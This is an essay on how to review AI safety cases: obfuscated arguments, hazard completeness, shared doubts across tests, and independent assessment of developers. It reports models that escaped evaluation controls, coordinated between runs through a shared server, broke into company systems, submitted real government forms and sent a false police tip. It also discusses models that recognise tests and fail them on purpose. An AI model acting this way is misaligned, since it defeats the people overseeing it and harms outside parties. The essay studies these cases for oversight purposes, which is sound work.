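*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend opposing answers by breaking them into smaller claims until a less expert judge can decide one. People played all the parts, and the questions included physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

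The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules now let an opponent ask them what they mean. But the researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its errors are. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim with another of the same kind. After many repetitions, they have a long list of plausible claims, several of them false, that together support a false answer.

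For example, a fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of the ten claims must be false. The opponent can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the number is large enough. Bisection fails because the opponent has no answer of their own to compare with the debater's at the midpoint.

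Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in 1,024 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of finding it, and would need to check 512 to have an even chance. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might spot the prime number trick, because finding factors is well known to be hard. But they could not find a reliable way to tell the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones, which could also be long and depend on many claims. Two of their honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. Among the claims at the bottom, the widest disagreement was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence.

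A decision-maker who reads a long safety case may face the same problem. The developer says an error is unlikely, and the reviewer says there must be one somewhere. The reviewer may have no good reason to think so, or may be an expert with good reason, because experts often know from experience that an answer is wrong but can't explain why in steps a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust a large argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be short enough for someone to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors would make it fail. A developer can work towards both goals by cutting unnecessary steps and adding independent support for the rest.

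The developer can also test whether reviewers would notice a flaw by planting 20 errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many they find. If they find 18, their failure to find a flaw in the original is reassuring, but it means little if they find only four. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which have already escaped the author's notice.

### A debate in which nobody has to find the flaw

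An author cannot always prevent obfuscation by writing out every step in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long even for an AI to produce, although the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead designed a protocol in which the prover, who argues for a claim, has to locate the estimator's error. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true, alone and in combination with the others. The prover then picks one of these claims, says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover gains points if the later probabilities show that the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named,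 and loses points if they show the opposite.

Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that one is certainly false and give each a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. The prover can gain much only by picking the false claim. If it picks a true claim, it shows that the estimator was wrong by only 10 percentage points, or by one point if it divides that claim into ten again. The estimator therefore wins without finding the flaw.

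The main theorem has two parts. Let q be the number of smaller claims at each split, d the number of levels, and ρ a measure of how easily errors in the smaller claims overturn the claim above.

- An honest prover can expect to score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful.
- Against any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score to at most P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here η is a small margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power.

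The first part assumes that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of error, the claim above has at most a ρε chance of coming out wrong.

In the paper's example of a stable argument, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2 per cent chance of a critical flaw, the chance that flaws overturn the majority is at most 8 per cent, even if they tend to occur together. A true conclusion that depends on all of q claims has a ρ of q. With 50 claims and the same 2 per cent chance of a flaw in each, the upper limit on the chance of error is 100 per cent.

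The second part holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. The protocol will therefore reject some true conclusions that the prover can't find a stable argument for, but on average a dishonest prover can't benefit from hiding a flaw. The definition of stability in an early version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the six authors found and corrected.

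The theorem doesn't apply directly to human reviewers. It concerns average results over many questions, and the estimator's strategy runs the prover's strategy many times, which a reviewer cannot do with a company's safety team. The required computing power also grows exponentially with q, so each claim can have only a few smaller claims beneath it.

But reviewers could borrow the idea of answering with probabilities. A reviewer who can't name the false claim might write, "I think at least one of these ten claims is false, and I give each a 10 per cent chance of being the one." The developer then has to say which figure is too high and provide evidence. If the developer can't do this for any claim, the decision-maker learns that nobody knows where the argument is weak. A reviewer could abuse this by giving every claim a low probability, so the decision-maker should pick a few claims, have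 someone investigate them thoroughly, and see whose figures were closer.

### Hazards missing from the argument

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The officers assessing the threat doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Moonrise Problem* takes this account from the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who asked whether a mathematical proof that the software was correct would have prevented the false alarm. It would not, because such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Engineers who forget to account for the moon in the program will probably also leave it out of the specification.

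A month earlier, a sceptic might have said that the designers couldn't have thought of everything. That would have been true, but a safety case that didn't mention the moon would have contained no specific claim that the sceptic could point to as the one this objection applied to.

The author can add a completeness claim, which states that the list of hazards, or of routes to harm, leaves out nothing important. The author should support it by describing how people searched, who took part and why they stopped. A reviewer who suspects that a hazard is missing but can't name it can then criticise the search.

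DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a claim of this kind because it did not prove that every route to harm through scheming requires stealth and situational awareness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls this omission surprising, because safety engineers usually list the hazards and routes to harm before arguing about each one. The paper's safety case for RobotCorp adds a breakdown of the routes to harm and controls for them.

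The completeness claim should sit near the top of the tree, because a missing hazard can undermine the whole conclusion. Barrett and colleagues treat a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported while a defeater against it is unresolved. An unanswered objection to the search for hazards would therefore leave the top-level claim unsupported, even if all the claims about known hazards were sound.

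AI companies have said little about how they search. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. The paper proposes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which other industries already use. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if it:

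- does not happen when it should;
- happens when it should not;
- happens too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops too soon or goes on too long.

In M's safety case, one control action is duty staff blocking a change. The question about timing would have prompted the company to consider a slow response on a Sunday. The question about blocking when they should not suggests a harm missing from the company's tree, that staff might block an urgent security fix customers need. The method doesn't guarantee a complete list. At Thule, it would have led engineers to ask what might cause a false warning, but someone would still have had to think of the moon as a possible cause.

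The company could also estimate how many hazards its search has missed by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one is probably missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same things, as they might if they had the same training. A reviewer could object to the choice of teams without naming another hazard.

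### One doubt behind many tests

A single flaw can undermine several pieces of evidence at once. Safety engineers worry about the same problem in safeguards, where they call it common-cause failure. For example, a power station might have two backup generators, but if both are in the basement, one flood can stop them both.

Suppose the company gives M five different tests of whether it can switch off the monitoring, and M fails them all. If M has the ability, each test has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five tests miss it is 0.032 per cent (0.2⁵).

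Now suppose most of that 20 per cent has a common cause. If M has the ability, there is a 15 per cent chance that it recognises all the tests and deliberately fails them. Otherwise, each test independently misses the ability about 5.9 per cent of the time. Each test still has a 20 per cent chance of missing the ability, but the chance that all five miss it is now about 15 per cent.

The table starts from a 20 per cent probability that M has the ability and assumes that M would always fail if it didn't.

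| Evidence | Chance of this result if M has the ability | Likelihood ratio | Probability that M has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M fails one test | 20% | 5 | 4.8% |
| M fails five independent tests | 0.032% | 3,125 | 0.008% |
| M fails five tests with the shared doubt | 15% | 6.7 | 3.6% |
| M fails ten tests with the shared doubt | 15% | 6.7 | 3.6% |
| M fails five tests with the shared doubt, and a check for deliberate failure finds nothing | 3.75% | 27 | 0.9% |

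With the shared doubt, five tests are only slightly better than one, and ten are no better than five. The final row uses the transcript check from Ben's case, which would catch deliberate failure three times out of four. This check reduces the probability to about a quarter of its previous value, which no number of similar tests could do.

A reviewer who examined the tests one at a time might never notice this. They could write "M may have recognised this test" beside each one, and the company could reply each time that the other four tests gave the same result. The objection would look minor each time because nobody had considered its effect on all five tests together.

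The company can prevent this by stating the shared condition once, as a claim that all five tests depend on: "M did not recognise these tests and deliberately fail them." The reviewer can then object once, and everyone can see how much of the argument depends on whether the claim is true. The claim needs its own evidence, such as the check in the table, because merely listing it as an assumption would show the doubt without reducing it.

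Once the condition is explicit, the company can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. For example, an access record can show that M's account lacks permission to stop the monitoring software, regardless of how hard M tried in the tests. All five tests can also be in doubt for the same reason if one team wrote them all or one faulty program graded them.

### Where the system ends and what counts as harm

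Some reviewers accept every claim in a safety case and still reject it because they think it describes the wrong system or the wrong harm. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, posted in November, that such disputes are especially hard to settle for advanced AI. Long is a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, and argues that anyone who applies their methods to a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field of theory about what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals.

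Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, but have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. They also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider harm from its intended use rather than from an attack. A model that works against its own safeguards doesn't fit well as either intended use or an attack, since nobody intended it and no outsider is involved.

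An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how hard it can be to draw the boundary around an agent. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, describes how models in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They turned an internal server for software packages into a message board and used it to share discoveries between test runs that were supposed to be independent. They eventually broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, the copy together with its tools, or the whole group of copies. Each answer suggests a different fix. Every claim in a safety case about one copy working alone could have been correct, and the case would still not have covered what happened.

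Reviewers can also dispute which harms matter. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises proposals that would let a company deploy a model only if auditors accept its argument that the model is safe. Westover objects that deployment is only one of the dangers an AI company creates. For example, thieves might steal its research and use it to build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never released one itself. Someone who holds this view could agree with everything in a deployment safety case and still think the company should stop.

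The York engineers answer that the developer has to decide these matters and defend the decision in the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they tie acceptable safety to a given context, so a safety case that leaves the system or its context vague is unfinished. Habli and colleagues call for a whole-system approach that goes beyond the model. A developer can ask whether copies of M can leave messages for one another on a shared server without having a theory of agency. If they can, the server belongs inside the system's boundary. Engineers also keep reviewing a safety case until the system is retired, so they can redraw the boundary when an incident shows that it was wrong.

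This answer works well for the OpenAI incident, at least in hindsight, but less well for a model whose abilities nobody understands. Engineers have to know roughly what a system can affect before they can draw a boundary around it. A developer can still make its choice of boundary open to challenge by writing, for example, "The system includes every server through which one copy of M can influence another." A critic can then dispute that claim by naming a server the developer left out.

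Evidence alone can't settle which harms should count. A critic who thinks M's safety case should cover theft of the company's research can write a rival top-level claim that includes it, and both sides can see how much of the existing tree would support the new claim. Someone with authority over the decision, such as the board or a regulator, has to choose between the two claims.

### Whether AI can find the flaws

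Checking a safety case is slow. One for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Language models could read all of it, so researchers have begun to test whether the models raise good objections.

In a 2024 study, Viger and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write defeaters for parts of two industrial safety cases. One was for a car's adaptive cruise control and had 317 nodes (claims, items of evidence and other elements). The other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and had 506 nodes. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner reanalysed the results in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026). They report 171 defeaters in one place and 172 in another (75 for the cruise control and 97 for the collider).

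Each defeater was supposed to include what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. Two human raters scored each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater for the collider was that a numbered claim relied entirely on a single system to detect stray particles. It scored 2 for what and where but only 1 for why, because the reason given was little more than that the system might fail.

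Each rater gave the top score to 67 to 73 per cent of the explanations of why the flaw mattered, but the raters often disagreed about which explanations deserved it. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
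| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The raters gave the same score to 56 per cent of the reasons in the cruise control case, which is no better than chance when two people each give the top score about 70 per cent of the time. They agreed most on whether the defeater pointed to a definite place in the argument, and least on whether the reason was good. Developers who use a model in this way can therefore expect objections that are clearly placed, but people will still have to argue about their merits.

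Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to predict the raters' scores, and report that it reduced subjectivity. But on the defeaters that had divided the raters, the software's scores for the reasons matched each rater's about as often as expected by chance (kappas between −0.09 and 0.10).

Yu and colleagues gave four language models a set of formal review rules and asked them to review safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, all written in Goal Structuring Notation. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but also invented others and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

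These models are all well behind the best of late 2026, so the results are probably a poor guide to what AI can do now. The quality of a model's objections also doesn't show how many flaws it missed. To measure that, researchers could plant different kinds of known flaws in a safety case, including a missing hazard and a doubt shared by several tests, and count how many the model locates.

More capable models should be able to check every step of a long argument, which would remove the need for random sampling. They would still struggle with an obfuscated argument if they couldn't find the error either. They might also share blind spots with the system under review, especially if the same company trained both. A developer that uses one of its own models to look for flaws should therefore add a claim to the safety case that the model would have found and reported them, and support it with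 a test on planted flaws.

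## Turning distrust of the developer into claims that can be checked

The company that built M also ran the trials, kept the logs and decided what to publish. A reader who distrusts the company therefore has a reason to doubt every item of evidence in its safety case.

Distrust of the company, like the suspicion that M recognised all its tests, applies to every result, so the company cannot remove it by running more tests. If a reader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the company, through dishonesty or carelessness, would report clean results even if M could switch off the monitoring, then those reports, taken together, can never have a likelihood ratio above 10 in favour of M being unable to do so.

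The company could add a claim that its reporting is honest, but nobody can test honesty in general. It would do better to make five narrower claims, because a reader may accept some and reject others:

- The trials ran as the company describes them.
- The company has left out no unfavourable result.
- Nothing it redacted would change a reader's view of a critical claim.
- Staff who think the safety case is wrong can tell the reviewer without risking their jobs.
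- The reviewer would lose nothing by rejecting the safety case.

A critic may doubt the test logs or doubt that staff can speak freely, and each doubt needs different evidence. More test logs, for example, will not satisfy a critic who thinks staff are afraid to speak.

### Whether the tests ran as described

When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it asked the company to complete an assurance checklist. This was a list of assumptions that METR expected its own assessment to depend on. They included the following:

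- No training had silently reduced the abilities under test.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance seen inside the company.
- Anthropic had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging the limits of the model's dangerous abilities.

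Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. If a checklist asks about a problem, a company can't later excuse its silence by saying that nobody asked, and a false answer is a definite misstatement. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.

METR could not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot compare them with anything else they know. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant staff had known that an answer was false, interviewing one of them at random would have had a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and interviewing twenty would have had about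 a 12 per cent chance.

Anthropic is known to have corrected only one answer, which was about pressure on the model's written reasoning. The error came from a miscommunication inside the company, and METR found it by asking for details. This suggests that the follow-up questions matter as much as the checklist.

People can also be sincerely wrong about what their own tests are doing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a disclosure by Anthropic in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's public website. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications during May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode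 to the government.

In another test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect this until late September. If a reviewer had asked in August whether any model under test had contacted the police, Anthropic could have honestly answered that it knew of no such case. Several items on METR's checklist have this weakness because they cover only what the developer knows.

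For a premise of this kind, the reviewer should ask for a record as well as the developer's assurance. M's company could hand over the network logs from the machines that ran the trials, and the reviewer could search them for outside connections. According to Hoefer, US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and, after an incident, to reconstruct what their agents did. But the company still decides what the logs cover, and engineers who are wrong about a test machine may also set up its logging incorrectly.

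A secure enclave can remove some of this reliance on the company. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that produces a signed record of the software it ran. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that used one to run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both parties had to approve a run before it started, and they fixed in advance who would receive the result. The method added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Some code remained closed to inspection because Google found it too large a task to run the model entirely on open-source components. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation involved in the pilot, knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the record, so anyone relying on it still had to trust Google to some extent.

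Even a perfect enclave would show only that a particular test ran on a particular model. The company could still have run ten tests and reported only the most reassuring one.

### Whether the company left anything out

Reviewers who see only what a company sends them are unlikely to notice what it held back, and they can learn more by working inside the company. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors who will work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover on-site work in a secure environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

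The assignments differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
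|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) to date | Samples of the model's versions, its transcripts and the monitoring records from that run |
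| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

OpenAI already divides Apollo's assignment into four claims that critics can dispute separately. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. For example, a critic can accept the first three and still reject the fourth.

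Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then be able to see what OpenAI refused, but won't know what the withheld records contain.

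All this is less than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

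The complaint about scope applies to the inference from one part of a model's training to all of it. An assessor who examines one part can report finding no incentive for subversion there. To conclude that none of the training gave the model such an incentive, OpenAI would also have to argue that the rest was similar, or show separate evidence about it.

A six-week pilot also leaves a gap, because the developer may change the model or its monitoring after it ends. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least once a quarter.

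### Checking the list of unresolved problems

A company may also fail to tell a decision-maker about problems it has already written down. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the Nimrod accident found a failure of this kind. A log of defeaters makes such failures harder, but only if someone reads it.

BAE Systems, which drew up most of the Nimrod's safety case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified" when it handed over its work in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave a misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, both to the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft and to QinetiQ, the team's independent adviser. He also found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the company's reports.

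The unresolved hazards were in those reports, so an adviser who opened the reports could have counted them. The reviewer of M's safety case should count the open defeaters in the original log and not rely on the company's summary. The person who approves the use should sign a statement that gives the number of defeaters still open and names those that affect a critical claim.

This check can fail if the company closes defeaters too easily, for example by marking a doubt as "answered" because an engineer promised to look into it. The reviewer should reopen a random sample of the closed defeaters and see whether the recorded evidence answers them.

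### Whether redactions hide something that matters

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as information that would help an attacker or a competitor. But a reader who sees a black bar can't tell whether it covers a trade secret or the weakest point in the argument. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted versions of its 2025 report and asked it to judge the redactions publicly on four criteria:

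- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

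METR found that the redactions were relatively small. They covered Anthropic's training data filtering, its training methods, differences between model generations and the progress of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers know which passages are incomplete. METR agreed that the removed details were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models, and thought publishing them would have added little to transparency or safety.

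The only redactions material to METR's assessment concerned the evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Part of that evidence was an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which measures how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would need to reach the same performance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic said in the public report that it had shared this estimate with METR. On this point, readers depend on a figure that they cannot see and that METR could not directly verify.

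The materiality criterion is also narrower than a hostile reviewer would want. A redaction might not bear on any of METR's disagreements but still matter to a critic with a different objection. A better test would be whether the redacted passage supports a critical claim, because that does not depend on what one reviewer disputes.

OpenAI's publication terms include a similar check after the assessors have written their reports. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

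This restriction affects safety cases for internal use most, because the model may never be released. A critic of such a case could read Transluce's whole public report and find nothing about that model. The committee would have the results, so the critic would then ask whether the committee had read them and what it did in response.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix the flaws they find before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. The assessor should still publish what it originally found and when, or readers will see only the repaired system and overestimate how well the company finds its own mistakes.

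### Whether staff can speak freely

Employees may know about a failed test that is missing from the documents a reviewer receives. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on, such as the system card for Opus 4. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report. It also said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations under its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

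Anthropic's answer was narrower than METR's question. It would not have covered an employee's complaint that the system card was misleading unless the employee also alleged that someone had broken the policy.

The value of such an answer also depends on how likely staff are to report a problem. Suppose employees never report a flaw that does not exist. If they would report a real one nine times out of ten, the absence of reports has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of there being no flaw. If they would report it only one time in five, the ratio is 1.25, and the reviewer learns almost nothing from the absence of reports. A company can support its answer by showing how many safety concerns of any kind its staff raised in the past year and what it did about them.

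OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith. A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a company keeps such a promise.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini,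 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking information to the press and say they do not believe they went beyond the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outside parties. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow the company's policies while OpenAI was still developing them for an unprecedented investigation.

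Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says she had permission for this access for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. It also says Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

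The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, but a reviewer doesn't need to know that to assess whether staff can speak freely. Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid outside reviewers to be safe. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. A reviewer can check whether a company has written such rules and ask a sample of staff whether they understand them.

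OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors, announced the following month, partly address this by approving some conversations in advance. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee could not report a problem this way without the company knowing.

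Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An attestation makes the company responsible for a statement that began as one engineer's remark, and it guards against publishing a misunderstanding. It does not protect the engineer, since OpenAI may be able to work out who made the remark.

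For M's safety case, the reviewer should choose which employees to interview, speak to them privately and report how many declined. The company should state in writing beforehand what employees may discuss. Some may still keep quiet for fear of dismissal, and the reviewer should treat many refusals as a reason for doubt.

### What the reviewer depends on

When a company chooses and pays its own reviewer, both have a reason to prefer a lenient review. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could use this power to exclude its toughest critics. An assessor can expose such exclusions by publishing how many people it proposed and how many the company turned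 down.

OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for the assessments. In financial auditing, cool-off periods can make people wait before joining a client they have audited. Conflicts can also involve whole organisations. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. That work may make models safer, but a reader should not treat it as an independent assessment.

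A reviewer who takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Transluce therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if this never affects its findings. A law requiring developers to admit auditors would reduce this dependence. A developer could also promise to invite the same reviewer back whatever the verdict, or let an independent board committee choose the reviewer.

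Confidentiality agreements give the company another form of influence. Anthropic reviewed METR's 2025 text before publication because the two had signed a nondisclosure agreement. METR says that Anthropic made no changes and that the process did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. But they had only an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for leaks, not approving conclusions about safety. Putting that understanding in writing would give readers something firmer to rely on if a company objected to a reviewer's findings.

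METR has been open about the limits of its methods. When it announced the 2025 review, it said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith on many points. It also said that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A reviewer can make this admission more useful by stating which claims still depend on the developer's word. For M, the reviewer might write:

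| Claim | What the reviewer checked | What still depends on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| The trials ran as described. | Network logs from all four set-ups | That the logging software recorded every connection |
| The company left out no unfavourable result. | Every test of M in the company's database | That nobody ran tests outside the database |
| No redaction hides anything critical. | The full text of all 14 redacted passages | One estimate of computing power that the reviewer could not recalculate |
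| Staff can speak freely. | Private interviews with 18 of the 20 employees the reviewer chose | That nobody put pressure on the two who declined |
| The reviewer would lose nothing by rejecting the case. | The contract, under which a board committee chose the reviewer for a fixed fee | That the company will admit the same reviewer next time |

A critic who still distrusts the company can pick an entry in the last column and propose a way to check it. For example, if M runs on rented computers, the critic could ask the cloud provider for its own record of the computing time M used. A large amount of unexplained time would suggest that the company ran tests it did not report.

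## How far company frameworks and safety documents meet the test

The company that built M is invented, so it can word its claims as narrowly as any critic would like. Real AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks and risk reports, which do part of the work of a safety case. A hostile reviewer can put five questions to either:

- Does the company define the harm it wants to prevent?
- Did it fix its threshold for action before it saw the results?
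- Does it write down how it got from the evidence to the decision?
- Does it list the objections it knows about?
- Does it state what would overturn its conclusion?

### Anthropic's numbered claims

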